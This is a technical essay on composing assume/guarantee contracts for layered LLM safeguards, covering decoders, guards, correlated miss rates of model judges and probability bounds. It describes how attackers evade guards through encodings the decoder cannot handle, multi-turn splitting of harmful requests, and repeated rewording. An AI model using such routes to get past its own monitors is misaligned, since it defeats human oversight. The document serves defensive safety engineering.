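*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies this to a simulated warehouse robot that must drive to a dock while staying at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its path. Every component exists except the controller that sets speed and turning, which a language model will write. The controller's specification needs more than reaching the dock and keeping the distance, because the perception system reports the worker's position accurately only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. A controller that swerves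 to avoid the worker could therefore lose track of the worker. The quotient includes the limits on turning that perception and two other components rely on, so the language model receives them as part of its task.

Damera and colleagues also prove that some faults of this kind can't show up in tests that replace the neighbouring components with ideal stand-ins. An ideal perception system is accurate however fast the robot turns, so it has no assumption for the controller to break. Testing a guard on plainly worded requests has the same weakness, because it amounts to testing the guard behind a perfect decoder.

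Now suppose that the guard and reguard exist and the decoder is the missing component. The system's goal is to block every legible harmful request in a listed encoding. If we require the reguard to work on every such request too, A′ contains three conditions:

1. The restatement keeps the harm recognisable.
2. The transcription contains the whole request.
3. The guard can recognise the harm in the transcription without decoding.

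The quotient makes all three the decoder's responsibility. The decoder's contract already includes condition 1. It lacks condition 2, as the table above shows, and the team should add it, perhaps by requiring the decoder to copy a minimum share of the legible words in a picture.

The decoder can't help meet condition 3, because a program is still a program after the decoder copies it faithfully. Damera and colleagues point out that a quotient can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to build, since the algebra describes only sets of runs and not what a component can see or control. The team must either meet condition 3 by choosing a guard that recognises code or accept that the reguard is a backup that won't work on every request.

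### When the guard and the target rely on each other

The 2024 survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* says there may be no clear division of responsibility between a model and its guardrails, and that the two should work together towards shared objectives. This is a reasonable design goal, but it makes it easy to write contracts in which the model and the guardrails each rely on the other.

Suppose a guard reads the target's draft answer and sends back a risk label, and the target revises its answer to suit the label. The guard's developer guarantees correct labels, assuming the target doesn't disguise harmful content. The target's developer guarantees that the target won't disguise harmful content, assuming the labels are correct. Four outcomes are possible.

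| Label correct? | Answer undisguised? | Guard's contract satisfied? | Target's contract satisfied? | In the composed assumption A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the target produces a disguised harmful answer and the guard labels it wrongly. Both still satisfy their contracts, because each one's assumption was false. The composition proof is still correct, but it does not cover this row, which lies outside A.

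The composed contract is useful only if something prevents the case in the last row. No user or operator can do that, because only the guard and the target control the label and the answer. Benveniste and colleagues call two contracts incompatible when their composed assumption restricts something that only the components control. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a software tool for composing contracts that avoids this problem by returning an error when two components feed each other and both have assumptions about what they receive.

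The usual repair is to make one guarantee hold without depending on the other components. The target's guarantee in this report already does, because the team measures how many harmful requests the target answers when it runs alone. The target's assumption about the other components matters only for the result of the whole system. The team could make the guarantee of a guard that reads answers similarly independent by measuring its miss rate on answers deliberately disguised with apologies or in other ways.

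Some circular contracts are sound. If each component's behaviour at one step depends only on what the other did at earlier steps, and the first step is safe, then every later step is safe by induction. The contracts have to state this dependence on earlier steps explicitly, and the two in the table don't.

### Where the algebra stops helping

The algebra can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate examine how contracts might help engineers reuse software and its safety evidence. They warn that no list of assumptions can be shown to be complete. Developers can't reliably list everything their software depends on, and a formal model may oversimplify the world. They conclude that engineers still have to analyse each component in the system where it will run, even if all its stated assumptions hold.

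Contracts can fit together even when one of them is impossible to satisfy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some precisely defined policies, no such algorithm exists, so no guard can satisfy a contract that demands both guarantees.

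Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related result: no algorithm can always predict whether an agent that can run programs will run one that behaves like a given dangerous program. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but in general the computation is far too large to carry out. It is therefore risky for a contract to assume that the agent never runs dangerous code, unless the team restricts the agent enough to check this. These results rule out perfect guarantees in general, which isn't a problem for contracts with measured error rates, like those for the guard and target. They don't establish how often a particular guard fails.

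Adding a component can make a system less safe if it changes what other components receive. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, putting a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3 made the Qwen system less safe. In the algebra, adding a component can only remove runs, because M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ is never larger than M₁ ∩ M₂, but this assumes that the existing components stay the same. The decoder changed the guard's input, and a guard that reads restatements is a different set of runs from one that reads the user's text, even if they use the same weights. Whenever a team rewires the pipeline, it has to rewrite the contracts of the components whose inputs changed.

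Safety is also hard to assign to components. Graydon and Bate give the example of software that estimates the fuel level in a heavy vehicle. The software has no mass or energy, so it can't hurt anybody directly, but a misinformed driver may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles become uncontrollable when they lose engine power. The harm from a guard's error likewise depends on where the guard is used. Passing a question about lethal drug doses might be right in a tool for hospital pharmacists and dangerous in an app for teenagers, and the guard's contract doesn't distinguish the two.

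Other properties belong to a component but depend on where it runs. Graydon and Bate give the example of worst-case execution time, which changes with the processor, the compiler and their settings. They suggest that every contract should state how much confidence it deserves and whether it is likely to change, and that figures measured on another system should be used only to help choose a component. A miss rate published by a guard's developer is a figure of this kind. They also find no evidence that two components certified at one safety level amount to a system at the next level up, which is a reason not to assume that two mediocre guards together make a good one.

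### Is safety non-compositional?

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes a much more general objection. It proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone, and concludes that no architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety.

The proof represents an agent as a set of capabilities. Each rule adds new capabilities once the agent has all the ones the rule requires. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains every capability that an agent starting with A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

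Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe but their union isn't, which completes the proof. For example, let u₁ be the ability to read a company's customer records, u₂ the ability to send email to outsiders, and f the ability to leak the records. The failure needs a rule with at least two inputs, because if every rule had a single input, anything the two agents could reach together would already be reachable by one of them alone.

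The theorem is correct, but I don't think the conclusion about architectures follows from it. The proof checks what each agent can do when no other component supplies anything. A contract would have to state that as an assumption. The first agent's contract would assume that no other component supplies u₂, and guarantee that the system never reaches f. The second agent's contract would assume that no other component supplies u₁. When a team combines the agents, each one breaks the other's assumption, so the check on paper fails, as it should.

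Spera lists three differences between this result and reasoning with contracts. The most substantial is that a contract check covers a fixed set of components, while some agents pick up new tools as they run, and each new tool could break an assumption that held before. For such systems Spera recomputes the closure after every change, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. The other two are really similarities. One is how hard the safety audit is to compute, which Spera says is in line with known results for composing contracts. The other is that the harm comes from two components that both meet their guarantees, but the refrigerator in the hot garage also spoils the food without violating its contract.

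Both methods depend on somebody knowing that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A team that hasn't noticed the danger would leave it out of both the contracts and Spera's rules. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use sessions contained a step that needed several capabilities at once, so there are many combinations to consider. However, that figure counts ordinary dependencies, not harmful ones. Spera also acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, since security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades.

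The theorem exposes a gap in the guard's contract. The two capabilities could be two answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Franco and Gershenson trace this attack through several earlier papers. The contracts above treat each request as a separate run, so they can't describe it. A team worried about this attack has to define a run as a user's whole history and give the guard enough of that history to judge it.

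### Do agents need three separate layers?

Bensalem and colleagues accept that contracts compose but argue that an agent needs at least three of them. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

A user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's authority and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer then uses sensor data to check that the building is in a state the robot is certified for. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. A functional layer controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee satisfies the next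 layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues attach probability bounds to this chain of guarantees.

The argument depends on when information becomes available. Two executions can have the same plan even though room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. A check that reads only the plan must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Two executions can also have the same plan and the same building, but with the robot bumping into somebody in only one. A check that finishes before the robot moves can't distinguish these either.

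From this they derive three requirements: authorise the plan before execution, check the world after observing it, and check the movement while it happens. They then consider every way of merging two of the three layers and conclude that each merged design either violates a requirement or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

Bensalem and colleagues oppose the position of *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), which calls for building guardrails systematically, with a multidisciplinary team and a combination of learned and symbolic components. They describe this as the most systematic proposal for a single layer that filters the model's inputs and outputs. They don't dispute its engineering value, and Dong is an author of both papers. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because the 2024 paper is about managing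 conversations between language models and people, where there may be no building to inspect or robot arm to control.

The timing argument is convincing. A check can't use sensor data that doesn't exist yet, so an agent like the care robot needs checks at three different times. The claim that such an agent needs three separately certified layers is weaker. A single component could check the plan, then the building, then the movement, and meet all three requirements. Bensalem and colleagues count that as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, which makes the claim true by definition. They do show that separate layers are easier to audit, which is a good reason to prefer them but doesn't make them necessary.

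The case against merging the operational and functional layers is also circular. It requires the verdict on the building to be fixed before the robot moves because the functional layer's contract relies on that verdict, but this contract is part of the chain the argument is meant to justify. The need to observe the world first does not require a fixed verdict. A monitor that rechecked the building at every control step would meet the stated requirements and would also detect if room 18 closed while the robot was on its way. The operational layer itself keeps checking during execution.

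The number three also depends on the kind of agent. A chatbot that only answers questions has no movement to control, so the argument gives no reason for it to have a functional layer. The argument does give a reason to check the target's answers as well as the requests, because the decoder and guard, however good, finish before the answer exists, and one answer to a request can cause harm when another would not.

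## Calculating a system-level failure rate

The decoder's contract allows it to fail to preserve the harmful content in up to 5% of harmful requests, and the guard's contract allows it to miss up to 5% of the remaining harmful requests. To calculate the whole system's failure rate from these limits, a team has to know what each probability refers to and how the components' failures are related.

### What the probability refers to

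*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) extends the embedded-systems theory to random events. It divides everything a component doesn't control into a random part, with a known distribution, and an open part, which the contract leaves unspecified. A component satisfies its contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random part takes values for which the component keeps its guarantee whatever happens in the open part.

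For a refrigerator, the random part could be power cuts and the open part could be how often the owner opens the door. The level is 0.99 if, in 99% of possible histories of the power supply, the food stays cold however often the owner opens the door.

For a defence, the random part could be a harmful request drawn from a list, and the open part could be the attacker's choice of attack. The level is then the share of requests for which every attack in the set fails, which is one minus the best-of-suite rate.

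Delahaye and Caillaud also prove that if two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, together they satisfy the composed contract with level β₁·β₂. This product rule requires the components to have separate, independent sources of randomness, and neither may control an input that the other treats as random. A decoder and a guard don't meet these conditions, because both depend on the same request and the guard takes the decoder's output as its input.

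Later work extended the theory. *Probabilistic contracts* (Legay, Delahaye and Caillaud, 2011) added availability, the share of time a system works. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* puts the randomness inside the component, which suits a language model that samples its answers. Hampus and Nyberg cite machine learning as one reason contracts need probabilities.

### Chains and stacks

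In a *chain*, every guarantee must hold. The decoder and guard form a chain because the decoder has to keep the harm recognisable and the guard has to flag it. In a *stack*, harm gets through only if every layer misses it. The four-component pipeline has both structures, since the reguard and the target are backups for the decoder–guard chain.

Correlation has opposite effects on the two. Suppose two components succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂, and let C be the covariance of their successes, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to succeed and fail together. Then

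P(both succeed) = s₁s₂ + C

P(both fail) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + C

The same C appears in both lines. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and illustrate it with 6,000 tasks in which one copy of a small model handed its work to another copy. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%.

| Outcome | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
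| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

The correlation adds about 21.6 percentage points to each row. Compared with what you would calculate by multiplying their individual rates, the pair is much more reliable if the task needs both copies to succeed, but much less reliable if the second copy is a backup for the first.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' advice against multiplying reliabilities across components that share a model is good for stacks but too strict for chains. They prove that the product is a safe underestimate of reliability for a two-component chain with positive correlation. The same holds for longer chains if each component's success is positively correlated with the joint success of all the later ones.

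### Bounds for a chain

Suppose three layers hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. They fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, so at least one of them fails at most 6% of the time, and the chain holds with probability at least 0.94. In general, for n layers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min pᵢ

These are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes them as the best possible bounds when we know only the separate probabilities. Here they give a range of 94% to 97%, and independence would give 94.1%. For reliable layers, then, a team loses almost nothing by making no assumption about correlation. With unreliable layers, the lower bound quickly becomes useless, falling to zero for four layers at 75% each.

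A team that has measured the layers in order can use the chain rule, which is exact:

P(all hold) = p₁ · p₂|₁ · p₃|₁₂

Here p₂|₁ is the probability that the second guarantee holds given that the first did, and p₃|₁₂ is the probability that the third holds given that the first two did. This form suits contracts because the guard's miss rate is already conditional on the restatement carrying the harm. With the 5% limits for the decoder and guard, the first run blocks at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of harmful requests, so at most 9.75% get past it. The guard's 95% must be measured on restatements in which this decoder preserved the harm.

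### Correcting a published bound

Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for their three-layer chain. Two of them are the lower bound from separate probabilities and the chain rule, and a third is the exact inclusion–exclusion formula. The other, which they label B2, is supposed to improve the lower bound by using data on how often pairs of layers fail together. Write F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the three failures. As printed, the bound is

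P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(F₁ ∩ F₂) + P(F₁ ∩ F₃) + P(F₂ ∩ F₃)

This formula is wrong. Suppose the three layers always fail together, with probability 0.1. The system is safe with probability 0.9, but the formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1.0.

The exact formula also subtracts P(F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ F₃), the probability that all three layers fail at once. B2 omits this term, so for three layers it is an upper bound on safety, not a lower one. The mistake is visible in the paper's appendix, where layer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, pairwise overlaps of 0.02 and a triple overlap of 0.004 give 0.830 under B2 and 0.826 under the exact formula.

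A correct version uses fewer overlaps. Draw each layer as a point and join the points with n − 1 lines so that all of them are connected and there are no loops. This is a spanning tree, T. Then

P(safe) ≥ 1 − ΣP(Fᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ∈ T P(Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ)

This follows from Hunter's bound, as given in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017). We can derive the bound by adding the layers one at a time. Each new layer adds at most its own failures minus those it shares with any one earlier layer. If we subtracted its overlaps with two earlier layers, we would subtract twice any case where all three fail.

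For three layers, a spanning tree consists of any two of the three pairs, so the two largest overlaps give the best bound. In the appendix example, the bound is 0.77 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.81, safely below 0.826. When the three layers always fail together, the bound is 0.9, which is exact. Bensalem and colleagues cite a bound by Kwerel for this step, but *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that Hunter's bound is always at least as good.

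The appendix's second problem is that its inputs are inconsistent. It gets 0.826 from the exact formula and 0.857 from the chain rule, but the chain rule is also exact, so the two results should agree. If the second layer fails 10% of the time, and 2 percentage points of that overlap with the first layer's failures, then it fails in 8 of the 95 percentage points where the first layer holds. That makes p₂|₁ equal to 0.916, not the 0.94 in the appendix. The numbers are only illustrative, and neither problem affects the other formulas, but a real team could easily make the same mistake by taking its overlaps from one test and its conditional rates from another.

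Bensalem and colleagues also warn that B2 rises with the overlap while the true risk increases. The warning would be right for a stack, but for a chain with fixed failure rates the true risk falls, because more overlap leaves fewer cases in which any layer fails.

### Bounds for a stack

Now let q₁ to qₙ be the layers' miss rates on the same harmful requests. The joint miss rate satisfies

max(0, Σqᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min qᵢ

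Two layers that each miss 10% can together let through anywhere from 0% to 10%. Testing them separately shows only that the stack is at least as good as its best layer, and even that assumes no layer changes what another receives.

To narrow the range for two layers, a team can measure φ, the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the identity

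P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + φ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful requests pass both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging agents' actions. At that φ, the share that pass both is 0.01 + 0.43 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.9%. This is nearly five times the rate for independent layers, but the second layer still roughly halves the number of harmful requests that get through.

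A moderate φ can hide a useless layer when the miss rates differ. For q₁ ≤ q₂, Yang gives the largest possible value as

φ_max = √(q₁(1 − q₂) / (q₂(1 − q₁)))

If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, φ can't exceed 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it doesn't lower the joint miss rate. A team should therefore report φ with both miss rates, or just the joint miss rate.

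Pairwise measurements are not enough to determine the joint miss rate of three or more layers. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of requests and every pair is independent, so each pair jointly misses 1%. Multiplying the three individual rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. It is 1% if every pair misses the same requests, and 0% if no two pairs miss the same request.

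Here is what this means for the invented contracts. The first run misses at most 9.75% of harmful requests and the target alone answers at most 20%. If we ignore the reguard and take both limits as the actual rates, the share that gets a harmful answer is

- 1.95% if the failures are independent
- 7.1% at φ = 0.43
- 9.75% in the worst case

The system contract limits the best-of-suite rate to 10% over eleven attacks, which is a harder requirement. A request counts as safe only if all eleven attacks fail, so the best-of-suite rate can be as high as the sum of the separate rates. Even if every attack succeeded only 1.95% of the time, the sum would be 21%. To guarantee 10% without knowing how the attacks overlap, the team would need an average success rate of at most about 0.9% per attack. The component limits therefore can't guarantee that the system meets this clause, so the team has to tighten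 them or measure the best-of-suite rate directly.

### False alarms add up

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through, so adding layers to stop more harmful requests can also stop more harmless ones. If four independent layers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, the system refuses 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of them. Without independence, the total could be as low as 5%, if all four layers refuse the same requests, or as high as 20%, if no two layers refuse the same request.

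The table shows what happens as a team adds layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and refuse 5% of harmless ones.

| Layers | Harmful passed, independent | Harmful passed, worst case | Harmless refused, independent | Harmless refused, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 14.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 18.5% | 20% |

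The refusal columns are almost the same, so a team can predict fairly well how many more harmless requests will be refused if it adds layers, unless the layers' false alarms overlap heavily. It is much harder to predict how many more harmful requests the layers will catch. Ideally, layers would miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones. A team has to measure these two correlations separately, the first on harmful requests and the second on harmless ones.

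Even the refusal calculation fails if the layers change one another's inputs. For their stack of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separately measured false refusal rates and got 60%, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. They point out that the layers run in sequence, so a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one receives. The formulas above apply only when each layer's rate is measured on the input it will get in the full system.

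### Why the rates are hard to estimate

The usual confidence bounds assume independent test cases, but Bensalem and colleagues object that each step an agent takes in a session depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a team tests a guard on 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and the correlation between errors in the same conversation is 0.5. By the standard correction, the 2,000 turns carry only as much information as about 190 independent ones.

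They also cite random sampling as a cause, since the same instruction can produce different plans. That is less convincing, because repeated random outputs from a fixed model can still be independent. The simplest remedy is to count whole sessions instead of steps. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for dependence between whole tasks, the largest effect they found would have made their confidence intervals only about 7% too narrow.

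Another option is a test that doesn't need independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting scheme in which an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each test that the system's success rate is above a target p₀. Each result multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If the chance of success, given everything so far, never exceeds p₀, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A team can therefore check after every test and issue a certificate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The certificate shows only that the success rate exceeded the target at some point. In one check, it stayed valid through 340 consecutive failures after it was issued. This is the correct mathematical behavior, but it means the team needs a separate alarm for a system that gets worse.

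The uncertainty in each layer's failure rate adds to the uncertainty in the system's. Suppose each of three layers in a chain passes all 200 of its tests. To be 95% confident in all three bounds at once, we can divide the 5% error allowance by three, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% on each layer's failure rate and 6.1% on the chain's. If we had instead tested the whole system 200 times without a failure, the bound would be 1.5%, with a third as many tests.

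If a team can't run the whole system, it can still improve the bound by recording which layers succeed together. Four layers have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a computer to find the lowest probability that all four succeed, across all distributions over these patterns that fit the measured rates within their margins of error. For four workers on 717 tasks, this lower bound was 24.6% using single and pairwise rates, and 41.2% after adding the rates for groups of three. All four workers actually succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, and that direct count would support a lower bound of about 50%. For a stack, the same search can find the highest probability that every layer fails.

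Fitting a standard model of correlation instead can be misleading. Bhardwaj and colleagues built two artificial three-component systems with identical success rates for each component and each pair. All three components succeeded together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other, but the fitted model predicted 39.2% for both. For the second system, the model's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and only 1% with 2,000 tasks, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

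Two layers built on the same model can fail for the same reason. Bensalem and colleagues treat this mainly as a source of overly cautious estimates, which is right for their chain. In a stack, however, estimates that assume independence are too optimistic when the layers share a model. The guard and reguard of Zhang and colleagues run the same model, so multiplying their miss rates isn't valid. But the correlation needn't be positive. With Base64, Qwen failed as the decoder but almost never gave a harmful answer as the target.

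Every miss rate applies to a particular distribution of requests, and an attacker can deliberately change that distribution. Even without an attacker, Yang's rule-based layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from outside the domain its rules targeted. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard let through 3% of attacks from one method and 19% from another that used about a thirtieth of the search budget.

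The φ identity is also limited, because it applies only when both layers receive the same input. A common experiment optimises a separate attack against each layer and then compares which harmful topics got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that this does not measure whether the same prompt gets past both layers. Both layers may fail on the same topic but on different prompts, each of which the other layer would have caught.

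The failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each new wording of a request has an independent 1% chance of passing a stack, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from the responses will usually do better, because they can move towards requests that every layer misses. No value of φ measured on a fixed set of requests accounts for this.

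### Guarantees that degrade gradually

The refrigerator's contract guarantees no more at 33 °C than it did in the 40 °C garage. Bensalem and colleagues propose *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. A robust contract for the refrigerator might guarantee that the inside warms by at most half a degree for each degree above 32 °C outside. At 34 °C, the food would still be at 6 °C or below.

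This needs a measure of how far the assumption has been violated. Temperature has an obvious scale, but nobody has a good measure of how far a classical Chinese riddle is from a plain English request. Methods such as SmoothLLM can tolerate a few changed characters, but the number of changed characters is not a reliable measure of how much the meaning has changed. A few characters can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable measure for language exists yet.

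Agent Behavioral Contracts, the framework that Bhardwaj and colleagues build on, takes a different approach and allows for recovery. It divides rules into hard ones, which the agent may never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent satisfies its contract at (p, δ, k) if two conditions each hold with probability at least p:

1. It follows every hard rule at every step.
2. Whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps.

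With ten soft rules, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, an agent that follows only seven rules at some step has three steps to get back to eight. (In the definition, δ is the tolerated shortfall, although Bensalem and colleagues describe it as a confidence level.) This recovery period works well for rules about tone or formatting. A ban on harmful answers has to be a hard rule, because behaving well three steps later doesn't undo a harmful answer.

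A simpler kind of gradual guarantee needs no measure of distance. If a guard misses a share q of harmful requests when its assumption holds, and the assumption fails for a share ε of them, then

miss rate ≤ (1 − ε)q + ε

With q at 5%, the bound is 5.95% if the decoder loses the harm in 1% of requests and 14.5% if it loses the harm in 10%. A team can use this bound for any mix of requests for which it can estimate ε. But an attacker who finds an encoding that the decoder can't handle will use it for every request, which raises ε to 1 and the bound to 100%.

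## Choosing layers that fail on different inputs

Separate miss rates don't determine the joint miss rate, so a team adding a layer should care less about how well the layer performs alone than about whether it catches what the others miss. Layering is standard security advice for language models, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the literature recommending it had not measured whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs. Software engineers faced the same question forty years ago.

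### Programs written separately

N-version programming means having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

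Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

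Copying doesn't explain this, since the common faults turned up at both universities. The students had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 configurations produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when 115 were expected. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that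 passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because groups of three programs averaged 131 failures per million tests, compared with 387 for single programs. That comparison is a bit misleading, because one program caused more than half of all the failures and any two sound programs outvote it. The share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two members had the same fault, which voting doesn't correct.

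Mixing models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs written by mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when the same model wrote all five.

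### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Components can fail together even if they have nothing in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model from the 1980s to AI systems that write and check software, and it works equally well for two guards. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the probabilities that each layer misses request x. If the layers are independent on any given request, then over all requests

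P(both miss) = E[m₁] · E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive if the same requests are hard for both layers. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are hard, and each layer misses 42% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but if the layers' misses are independent within each group, the true rate is 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 3.6%. For the joint rate to be 1% or less, different requests would have to be hard for each layer.

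### A rule layer and four model judges

Yang looked for layers that fail on different inputs among gates that screen AI agents' actions. Each gate reads a proposed action, such as a shell command, and decides whether to block it. The test set has 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. No attacker adapted the actions to the gates.

One gate is a layer of 174 rules that each search the action for a text pattern. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The table compares two of the possible pairs.

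| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Haiku is more accurate than the rules when each is used alone, but Opus and Haiku together let through about four times as many dangerous actions as Opus and the rules.

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would miss as much as the real stack does. If the k layers have miss rates p₁ to pₖ, their geometric mean is g = (p₁ · … · pₖ)^(1/k), and n independent layers that each miss g would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate gives

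n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and 29 of the actions they missed were the same. Each judge's miss rate g is therefore 59/560 = 0.105, the joint miss rate is 29/560 = 0.052, and n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. Together, the two judges provide about as much protection as 1.32 independent layers with miss rate g.

The count can't fall below a floor, because a stack never misses more than its best layer does:

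floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is exactly 1 for Haiku and Opus, since their miss rates are equal. For the rules and Opus it is 1.06, and the count is 2.06, slightly better than independence. The floor matters most for layers with unequal miss rates. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. When the blocklist is paired with a judge, the floor is 1.83 to 1.88, which is the count the pair would get if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. The actual counts, 1.91 to 1.97, are close to two full layers but only slightly above that floor.

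Under the stricter of Yang's two ways of counting misses, any two of the four judges count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules plus one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together count as only 1.65 layers, less than the rules plus any single judge. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of these four in turn gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, so using judges from different companies didn't clearly help.

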